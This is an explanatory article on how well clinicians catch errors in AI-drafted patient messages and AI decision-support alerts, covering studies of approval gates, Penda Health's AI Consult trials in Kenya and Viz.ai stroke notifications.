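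Biro and colleagues measured how often physicians catch such problems in an experiment that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. As Medical Economics reports, they asked 20 practising primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to fictional patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- One had a typing error in the name of a medicine.
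- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four AI-drafted replies that contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and between seven and nine, depending on the draft, sent the wrong reply unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. On average, a physician missed about two thirds of the wrong drafts.

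An edit is also poor evidence of a careful review. If at least 13 physicians missed an error and at most nine of them sent the draft unedited, then at least four edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that monitors its approval gate by counting edited drafts would have recorded those physicians as attentive.

Physicians missed visible errors in the drafts as well as omissions. At least 13 missed the misspelled medicine, and at least 13 missed the old vaccination advice. Only five recognised that the child with ketoacidosis was an emergency, perhaps because a reviewer can't see what the draft leaves out.

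Of the 20 physicians, 19 found the drafts helpful and 18 trusted the AI's performance. Fifteen thought the drafts were safe to use, but the physicians' own results give little support for this.

The experiment was small, and its patients were fictional, so mistakes could not harm anyone. Physicians also had to deal with all 18 drafts, whereas in practice they can ignore a draft they dislike. Because everyone worked from AI drafts, the experiment can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies from scratch. The result is still a concern for advisory designs as well as gates. In Kenyan clinics where an AI only advised, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found harmful advice in 115 patient encounters, and 67 such recommendations appeared in the final notes.

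### How many dangerous drafts get through

Biro and colleagues' experiment gives a catch rate of about one third, which can be used in the earlier formula for errors behind a gate. It doesn't give an estimate of *e*, the share of drafts that are wrong, because the researchers chose how many wrong drafts to include.

An older study gives a rough figure for *e*. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, used GPT-4 to write 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients and draft an answer to each. An oncologist checked the questions for realism, and six radiation oncologists assessed the drafts. They judged that sending the draft unedited risked severe harm in 11 of their 156 assessments (7.1%) and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it.

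If *e* is 7.1%, 71 of every 1,000 drafts would be dangerous. If reviewers catch a third of those, about 47 get through. The formula also includes errors that reviewers introduce, which neither study measured. Using the values from the earlier invented example, reviewers add about seven errors when they replace dangerous drafts and about five when they change good ones. That makes about 59 errors per 1,000 drafts, compared with 71 without review. If reviewers caught 90% of the dangerous drafts, the total would be about 31.

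In practice, fewer dangerous drafts would reach patients because clinicians use only some of the drafts. If they used a random fifth of the 1,000, about 14 would be dangerous, and they would send nine or ten of those uncorrected. Clinicians don't choose at random, but their choices may not screen out as many dangerous drafts as one would hope. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) was based on the expectation that clinicians would discard drafts with obvious flaws but might miss subtler errors of clinical reasoning.

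These totals combine an error rate from oncology with a catch rate from primary care, so they are only rough estimates. Newer models probably have a lower *e*, but that doesn't improve the catch rate and could reduce it if reviewers check less carefully.

### When the draft supplies the judgement

Chen and colleagues also compared what the oncologists wrote with and without drafts. The oncologists first answered the messages themselves, in 34 words on average. They then edited GPT-4's drafts, which averaged 169 words, until they considered them fit to send. The edited replies averaged 160 words and were much closer in content to the drafts than to the oncologists' own answers.

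Some of the added text was useful, such as advice on what to do if symptoms got worse. But the drafts were less likely than the oncologists' own answers to include an instruction to come in, urgently or otherwise, or the clinician's next steps. An oncologist who would have told a patient to come in that day could end up sending accurate information about side effects instead.

The drafts also increased the oncologists' agreement on the clinical content of their replies, from a kappa of 0.10, barely better than chance, to 0.52. Patients may well benefit from this consistency, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the physicians were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. If so, several physicians will make the same mistake when the model is wrong.

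### Use, time and length in hospitals

The first hospital studies found that clinicians didn't use most drafts and didn't save a significant amount of time. At Stanford, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts available to them over five weeks in 2023. Clinical pharmacists in primary care used 44%, while physicians and other prescribers there used 15%. Overall, the time clinicians spent on messages didn't change significantly, but their scores for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and they reported less exhaustion. Only 73 clinicians completed both surveys, and the study had no control group, so some of this improvement could have another cause.

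In San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues analysed 10,679 replies from 122 physicians, 52 who received AI drafts and a control group of 70 who didn't. With drafts, physicians spent about 22% longer reading before they began to reply. The time they spent writing didn't change significantly, and their replies became about 18% longer.

Clinicians' use of drafts has varied widely since then. Hu and colleagues' review of 23 studies includes live trials in which clinicians used between 12% and 36% of drafts. At one site, they used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. That share is far lower than the share of wrong drafts sent unedited in Biro and colleagues' experiment, probably in part because clinicians in practice can ignore a draft.

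In Groningen, 100 physicians started from the AI draft in 58% of 919 replies, but in more than half of those they discarded nearly all of the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues timed each step. The table gives medians, so the steps don't add up exactly to the totals.

| | Blank reply | Started from draft, kept under 10% | Started from draft, kept 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting the reply | 34 s | 54 s | 53 s |
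| Writing | 88 s | 100 s | 74 s |
| Total | 157 s | 171 s | 153 s |
| Length of the reply sent | 34 words | 37 words | 54 words |

A good draft saved 14 seconds of writing but added 19 seconds of reading. The four-second difference in total time could easily be chance. Physicians wrote longer replies in the same time, which helps if patients want longer replies, but the researchers didn't ask them. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because physicians chose when to use a draft and may have chosen the easier messages.

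A large New York health system did report a time saving. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) followed 75 staff for almost a year. The staff used 19.4% of drafts, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives the median response time as 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, but adds that reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the gain. If clinicians save 24 seconds on a fifth of their replies, spending six seconds on each unused draft cancels the saving. The AI also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that got no reply.

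AI drafts often differ from what the clinician wants to say. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' replies to patient messages with drafts from three language models small enough for hospitals to run on their own computers. When the models had no extra training, their drafts contained on average about 26% of the content of the clinicians' replies, and a clinician would have had to delete about 93% of a draft to turn it into her own reply. The models were especially poor at asking the patient questions, which a doctor often needs to do first.

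Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) concludes from this work that physicians may spend longer editing than they would have spent writing. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because Seegmiller and colleagues estimated editing from differences in the text and didn't time anyone. Physicians accept many drafts that differ from what they would have written, as the Boston oncologists did. The method counts such drafts as needing heavy editing, even though the physician may simply send them.

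Better models should reduce the editing that drafts need. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while those from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the hospital systems' drafts to need much less editing, but the study did not measure how much they actually needed.

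None of these studies shows whether patients became healthier or came to harm. The nearest evidence is a survey, described by Hu and colleagues, in which 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee preferred AI-drafted replies to human ones, although their satisfaction fell slightly when they learned that AI was involved. These preferences are weak evidence of safety, because a reply can be kind and easy to read even if it mistakes a dangerous illness for a stomach bug.

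### Why checking costs as much as writing

To answer a patient's message, a clinician has to understand the question, look up what she needs in the record, decide what to say, and type it. A draft removes most of the typing. If she checks the draft properly, she still has to do the other steps, and she also has to read the draft, compare it with the record, and think about what it leaves out.

Typing is a smaller part of answering a patient than it seems, so a draft saves a lot of time only if the clinician skips checking it. At 40 words a minute, typing a 34-word reply takes about 51 seconds. Reading a 169-word draft once at 240 words a minute takes about 42 seconds, before any checking.

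This makes the improvement in workload scores hard to interpret, because two different explanations would produce the same survey scores. Clinicians at Stanford may have felt less tired because they no longer had to start from a blank page, which would be a real benefit, or because they were thinking less about each answer.

*When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) uses the term "verification work" for the effort of confirming or rejecting AI output before acting on it. The essay is about alerts and risk scores, but its main complaint, that hospitals add this work without taking any other work away, applies to messages too. A clinician with 40 messages and no extra time has to check each one less carefully. The extreme form of this is batch signing, which critics accuse physicians who review insurance claims of doing.

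Even a clinician with enough time will find it hard to stay alert when most drafts are fine. The average clinician in the Stanford pilot started replies from about nine drafts in five weeks. If 7.1% of drafts were dangerous, she would start from a dangerous one about every eight weeks. If the model were ten times safer, she would do so about once every year and a half and would have little reason to expect it. Biro and colleagues suggest that something similar happened within their 18 drafts, since most contained no error.

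*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammogram experiment that shows how quickly trust can build. Radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI, and then 40 more, 12 of which were wrong. On the wrong ones, even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Fluent prose might make the problem worse because it conveys confidence, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

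*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey on AI-drafted clinical documentation, found that clinicians reported checking about 70% of the content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, while those who had encountered errors before checked more. Some of this incomplete checking may be sensible, since experienced users can concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong, but the survey couldn't distinguish that from complacency.

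### Remedies for inattentive review

The easiest remedy is to generate fewer drafts. A hospital can stop drafting replies to messages that don't need one and to the kinds of message its clinicians always answer from scratch. This leaves clinicians more attention for the remaining drafts, though it doesn't make them better at reviewing.

Warnings are also easy to add, but there is little evidence that they work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that 93% of warned participants in a classification task later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. But noticing that an AI makes mistakes is easier than finding a particular one. Most physicians who use these systems have also heard the warning already.

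Highlighting uncertain passages would point clinicians to the sentences most likely to be wrong. It might have helped with the outdated vaccination advice. It could hardly have helped with the child's ketoacidosis, because the draft didn't mention it, and an unmarked paragraph may look safer than it is. *Editing with AI* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence from a related feature, in which software highlighted what a language model changed when doctors told it how to revise its answers. The model failed to follow the instructions exactly in five cases, and the highlighting helped doctors find and correct such errors quickly. But software can't mark uncertain passages as reliably as changed words, because a model's estimate of its own uncertainty can be wrong.

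A second AI system, which isn't subject to fatigue, can also check the reply before it goes out. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* tested a language model that looks for errors from a fixed list of types. When the system retrieved relevant local context, it found more of the errors and raised fewer false alarms. Clinicians still have to read the remaining false alarms, and if there are many, they will start to dismiss alarms.

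A hospital could measure how often its clinicians catch errors in AI drafts by planting known ones. The software would occasionally insert a wrong draft, and if the clinician pressed send, it would block the message, show her the error and ask for a proper reply. The block must work every time, because a planted error that reached a patient could cause harm. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* shows that this kind of measurement is feasible, though it tested students rather than clinicians. The 639 students caught an average of 54% of 12 planted errors, and the rate differed measurably between groups working under different conditions.

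A hospital would need a fair number of drafts with planted errors. With 20 of them and a true catch rate of one third, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from about 13% to 54%, so it makes more sense to test a department than to rank individual doctors. The hospital should also count how often clinicians make correct drafts worse, since those who expect planted errors may start to see errors where there are none.

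The most demanding remedy is to require clinicians to write their own answer before they see the draft. This gives them something to compare the draft with, but they will already have done most of the work it was meant to save. It may also protect their judgement less than expected. In the study by Chen and colleagues, oncologists first wrote their own replies, apparently to the same messages, but when they later edited AI drafts, their replies still followed the drafts. They may have forgotten their first answers by then, or come to prefer the AI's.

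A shorter version seems more promising. Before seeing the draft, the clinician would choose whether the patient needs to be seen today, this week or not at all. If the draft's advice didn't match her choice, the software would show her both. This would take a few seconds and target misjudged urgency, the most common source of harm in Chen and colleagues' study. It would give the child with ketoacidosis a better chance of being seen that day, but it wouldn't help with a misspelled medicine.

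## Penda Health's AI Consult, which advises without blocking

Penda Health's AI Consult checks clinicians' work for mistakes after they write it, and the clinicians decide what to do about any it finds. It doesn't draft anything for them to sign. Penda is a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship, and who often has no senior colleague to ask.

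### How the software checks a visit

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe an earlier version of AI Consult that opened only when clinicians pressed a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct feedback. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs in the background.

AI Consult runs a check each time the clinical officer finishes typing in one of five fields of the electronic record and moves on: the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The software sends GPT-4o everything entered so far, without the patient's name, along with a summary of relevant guidelines and some examples of good and bad entries. The model returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.

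- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, and a bell appears that she can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem, and a pop-up interrupts her.

Penda had to experiment with the timing of the checks. It first considered running them only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The threshold for red also mattered, because clinicians who see too many unhelpful warnings start to dismiss them all, a familiar problem with drug-interaction alerts. Penda made missing vital signs a reason for red but relaxed its requirements for the patient's history, because meeting them would have forced clinicians to change how they work too much.

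### What a red result requires

The clinical officer must view and acknowledge the pop-up before she can continue, but she can then leave her plan unchanged. Korom et al. mention no requirement to give a reason or consult a colleague. If she changes something, the software checks the record again.

A red result is therefore still advice. It interrupts the clinician, but it isn't a hard stop, because she can dismiss the warning. Her acknowledgement shows only that she closed the pop-up and doesn't authenticate the AI's recommendation. If she prescribes an antibiotic and the software recommends removing it, she can acknowledge the alert and the patient still gets the antibiotic. With an approval gate, the removal would wait for her signature.

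Penda could make a red result block the prescription until the colour changed or a second clinician approved it. That would stop some bad prescriptions but delay good ones. One clinical officer complained that the software gave her a red result for prescribing an injection even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down, and a block would have made that patient wait.

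### The first study and OpenAI's part in it

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, choosing them at random within each clinic. For the rest, the software ran silently and logged the colours it would have shown. The analysis covers 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. There were 39,849 visits according to the abstract, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

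A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visit records without knowing which clinicians had the AI. The main results cover visits from 1 March, after staff had spent a month getting used to the software. The error rates in the table are approximate, calculated from the relative and absolute reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

| | Error rate without AI Consult | Error rate with AI Consult | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in the first month |
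|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

AI Consult's advice, which clinicians were free to ignore, seems to have prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. But raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the AI.

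The raters also saw only the written record. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement in history-taking may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better questions. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Such disagreement makes a real difference harder to detect, so it doesn't account for the improvement.

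OpenAI, which developed GPT-4o, was Penda's partner in the study. It funded the research, selected the physician raters, and helped analyze the data and write the paper, and several of the authors worked there. The raters did not know which group they were rating, which limits how far OpenAI's role could have affected their scores. But OpenAI had a lot at stake in the result, so an independent test was needed.

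The study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients. Patients' behaviour is also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

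Visits also took longer with AI Consult. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it, and the gap was largest in visits where the software ran many checks.

### Getting clinicians to act on red

At first, showing the alerts made little difference. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. It started at 35–40% in both groups, even though only one group could see the colours.

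Penda then began coaching its staff. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers discussed real cases in which acting on a red result had improved care. Each clinician also received a personal "left in red" rate and a ranking among peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the rest. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts improved for a while and then slipped back.

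The coaching probably helped, but Penda also fixed problems with the software, which was often slow during the first month and didn't reliably show red alerts. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were larger after the first month, but the margins of error overlap.

A low "left in red" rate also doesn't guarantee good care, because the same model gives the advice and decides whether the clinician has dealt with it. The physician raters found no treatment error in about 32% of visits whose treatment plan was still red at the end, and found an error in about 34% of those that ended green. A clinician who cleared every red alert would therefore sometimes change a sound plan, and one who relied on the green tick would miss many errors.

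### The randomised trial

A more rigorous test of patient outcomes followed within days. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

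The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two members of a panel of Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each reported event. Neither the callers nor the reviewers knew which group the patient was in.

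Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjusted result favours the group with slightly more failures, but differences between clinics could distort the raw comparison because the two groups were spread very unevenly over the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 AI patients and 401 others, and another had 90 and 585.

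The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, and its results make a benefit that large unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

In a review of records from 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts this finding in its title. But AI Consult lets clinicians copy its suggestions into their notes, so a better plan in the notes doesn't prove that care was better. The trial found no clear improvement in the specific decisions it examined,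 such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics or whether malnourished children saw a nutritionist.

AI Consult could still help a few patients greatly without changing average outcomes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits it with helping her find an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Such cases are a reason to keep studying the software, but one clinician's account can't show how common they are. In the trial, AI Consult improved what clinicians wrote down, but no study has yet shown that it makes their patients healthier.

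### Good advice ignored

Advice can fail because clinicians ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong, and the trial measured both for red alerts. The Kenyan panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, so they did not fully follow at least 723 of the 918 sound alerts. The panel thought the clinicians' handling of the alert was justified in only 284 cases.

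Unlike the coaching period of the first study, the trial offered no incentives to use the tool, which may be part of the reason. Clinicians can also have good grounds for refusing advice that looks sound, such as a test the patient can't afford, but the panel evidently rarely found such grounds.

Ignoring an alert usually did no visible harm, since about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure. In the first study, however, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died after the software had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the first month, when the alerts were unreliable. A young adult with chest pain also died, under the care of a clinician in the group without AI Consult, where the software logged red alerts about the heart and lungs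 without displaying them. Korom and colleagues concluded in their review that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths.

The infant's case doesn't show that Penda should have made red alerts stop clinicians from proceeding. A block might have saved the infant, but only if the software was working, and it would also have applied to the 42 alerts in every 1,000 that the panel judged unsafe or inappropriate.

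### Bad advice followed

Those 42 alerts suggest that clinicians at Penda ignored good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. But the count covers only red alerts, and when AI Consult wrongly shows a green tick, nothing warns the clinician. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the advice had created a new risk, but they were reviewing 12 safety reports, and staff can file a report only if they notice a problem. The safety study of AI Consult mentioned earlier looked directly for harmful advice and found some in the final notes.

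In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the design of a randomised trial in Pakistan to test how doctors respond to wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

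About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. Physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases for the group given only correct advice and 76.1% for the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the adjusted reasoning gap on those cases would be about 28 points.

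This is good evidence of automation bias in an advisory-only design. The physicians were trained to question the AI and didn't have to use it, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores. But the comparison group also had AI advice, and it was always correct. Part of the gap may therefore come from missing correct advice on three cases, and the trial doesn't measure how much worse the physicians did than they would have without AI.

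*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) does include answers without AI. Its 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly unaided and 82.6% with a language model's answer, so the advice helped overall. The effect depended on whether the physician thought that a source cited by the model supported its answer:

| | No cited source judged to support the answer | At least one judged to support it |
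|---|---|---|
| Physicians adopted correct advice that differed from their own answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physicians resisted incorrect advice that differed from their own answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians ignored most of the AI's good advice when it came without a convincing source, and followed most of its bad advice when it came with one. A convincing source added 43 correct answers per 100 disagreements in which the AI was right, and removed 57 per 100 in which it was wrong. It would therefore help overall only if the first kind of disagreement were at least a third more common than the second. However, the physicians themselves judged whether a source was convincing, and someone who already finds an answer plausible may be readier to see support for it, so the source may not have caused the whole difference.

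Hospitals need a way to make clinicians more willing to follow good advice but not bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one possibility with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a reliability rating for the advice with a green, yellow or red light. The ratings came from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. AI Consult's colours rate the clinician's work, so a separate rating of the AI's advice could help a clinician decide whether to act on a red alert. Warnings had far more errors to flag in the experiment than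 they would at Penda, because half of the advice was wrong.

### When the clinician's mistake shapes the advice

AI Consult's second opinion is less valuable than a fully independent one, because the model reads the clinician's notes and, at the later checks, her diagnosis and prescriptions. If she is mistaken, what she has typed may lead the model to make the same mistake.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect with 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning a model did before answering. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then saw the same case with a clinician's reasoning and was told to do its own analysis. In one version, the clinician was an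 expert whose list included the correct diagnosis. In the other, the list omitted the correct diagnosis, and some of the recommended next steps were harmful.

The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average with the expert's reasoning. Some of that gain must come from copying, since the answer was on the expert's list. They included it 5.4 points less often on average with the misleading reasoning, but the size of the drop varied widely between models. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult in both Penda studies, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

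GPT-4o also repeated most of the clinician's harmful suggestions, including 90% of those that independent clinicians judged to risk severe harm and 78% of those they judged to risk death. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 38% and 26%, respectively. A clinician who sees her own harmful suggestion repeated in the model's answer may mistake it for confirmation.

These numbers don't apply directly to Penda. The cases were much harder than most primary care cases, and Lopez and colleagues prompted the models for diagnoses, whereas AI Consult instructs its model to look for errors. The large number of red alerts shows that GPT-4o can contradict a clinician when prompted to. But the risk is greatest when a wrong diagnosis gets a green tick, which is also when Penda's clinicians are least likely to notice it.

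Some remedies need no action from the clinician. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. AI Consult costs about four cents per patient, so 20 runs would cost roughly 80 cents. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure of her reasoning also restored much of the lost accuracy in the three newer models they tested, and costs almost nothing. Penda could also run one check on the symptoms and test results alone, and alert the clinician if the model's diagnosis differed from hers.

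## The cost of waiting in stroke, sepsis and drug-interaction alerts

A block on Penda's red results would have made some patients wait, and the harm from waiting depends on the illness. The woman whose metformin dose needs a signature can probably wait a weekend, but a stroke patient loses brain tissue every minute. The evidence on the harm from such delays comes mainly from stroke alerts, sepsis alerts and an older trial of a block on a dangerous pair of drugs.

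### Stroke alerts that don't wait for a radiologist

In a large vessel occlusion, a clot blocks a main artery in the brain. Specialists can often pull it out through a catheter, a procedure called thrombectomy, but the benefit shrinks with delay. The patient first needs a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the arteries. The specialist ordinarily hears about the case only after a radiologist has read the scan and contacted the treating doctor.

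Software from the US company Viz.ai receives a copy of the scan, traces the large arteries and measures how far the contrast dye extends along them. If the dye-filled stretch is shorter than a fixed threshold, the software sends a notification to the specialist's phone without anyone approving it first. The notification links to a compressed preview of the images.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised this product in 2018 and created a new device category for it, "radiological computer aided triage and notification software". Under the regulation (eCFR), such software notifies a designated list of clinicians that urgent images are ready for review. It does not mark a location on the image or remove a case from the radiologist's queue. It runs in parallel with the standard of care, "which remains the default option for all cases".

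The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology*, describes what happens when the software is right and when it is wrong. The table compares these outcomes with those under a hypothetical gate that would require a radiologist to approve each alert.

| | Alert goes straight to the specialist | Alert waits for a radiologist's approval |
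|---|---|---|
| Software finds a real blockage | Specialist can look within minutes | Specialist hears after the radiologist has read the scan |
| Software misses a blockage | Radiologist can find it in the ordinary reading | Same |
| Software raises a false alarm | Specialist checks the images and disregards the alert | Radiologist can stop the alert |
| Software correctly sends nothing | Radiologist reads the scan as usual | Same |

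A gate would spare the specialist some false alarms, but it would lose most of the time the alert saves, because the alert would have to wait for the radiologist to read the scan and approve it.

The alert can't replace that reading, because the software misses some blockages and detects nothing else. In the 300-scan test submitted to the FDA, it detected 87.8% of blockages and correctly ignored 89.6% of scans without one. It misses more blockages in smaller branches. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a review, cites an evaluation in which sensitivity was 69.2% for blockages in the second segment of the middle cerebral artery, compared with more than 87.3% in the first. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* describes a comparison of two rival products on 50 patients, in which one missed 22% of large blockages and the other 26%. A hospital that treated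 the lack of an alert as proof that there was no blockage would leave such patients untreated.

False alarms also make up a larger share of alerts than a reader might expect from the 89.6% figure, because most scans show no blockage. If one in ten scanned patients has a blockage, about half of all alerts would be false, based on the FDA figures. That is tolerable when each false alarm takes only a few minutes of a specialist's time.

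The software still needs testing even though a radiologist reads the images later. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey) reports that in April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to conditionally exempt this and three other types of radiology software from review before sale. The petitioners argued that radiologists readily detect changes that affect a device's safety. The FDA replied that nobody may know whether the radiologist or the software was right about an individual patient until a wrong output has already led to a misdiagnosis.

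### Eleven minutes in Houston

In the FDA test, the software sent notifications for 44 patients with a blockage an average of about 7 minutes after the scan, compared with 59 minutes under ordinary care. Earlier notice helps a patient only if treatment also starts earlier. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether it did at four Houston-area hospitals.

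Stroke centres are always trying to speed up treatment, so a before-and-after comparison could credit the software with progress that would have happened anyway. The researchers therefore used a stepped-wedge design. All four hospitals sent their scans to the software from the start, but staff received no alerts until their own hospital's activation date. The hospitals switched on alerts one at a time, about six weeks apart, in random order except that the main academic centre went last. During the rollout, some hospitals therefore had alerts while others didn't.

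The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy between January 2021 and February 2022. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from 100 to 88 minutes after activation. The adjusted difference was 11.2 minutes, with a plausible range from about 4 to 18. Allowing for a general trend over time barely changed the estimate but widened the range to between half a minute and 22 minutes.

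The 11-minute gain is much smaller than the 51 minutes of earlier notice in the FDA test. The two studies involved different patients, but such a gap is expected because the team still has to examine the patient, decide on treatment and prepare the room. Some of the 11 minutes may not come from the alert. Activation also gave staff a shared messaging app and the scans on their phones, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that teams may have worked faster because coworkers could see how they were doing.

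It is unclear whether patients recovered better. Ninety days later, 42% of patients treated after activation could live independently, compared with 32% before, but after adjustment the odds could have been anywhere from 58% lower to four times as high. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%. Eleven minutes seems too little to explain that drop, and the researchers had no clear explanation. The trial enrolled only patients who had the procedure, so it could not measure how many strokes the software missed or how often it alerted specialists unnecessarily.

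Newer studies suggest an alert's value depends on whether anyone was waiting for the information. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports faster treatment with Viz.ai's software at another US hospital. But this was a four-year before-and-after comparison, and one author works for Viz.ai.

*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Catalonia, found that transfer decisions were no faster after a different AI product was introduced at two local hospitals that had to send patients elsewhere for a thrombectomy. A neurologist assessed each patient remotely and decided whether to transfer them, at first without the AI output and later with it. The median time from arrival to the transfer request was 59 minutes before the change and 61 after. The neurologist already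 assessed every suspected stroke, so there was probably little waiting for the software to remove.

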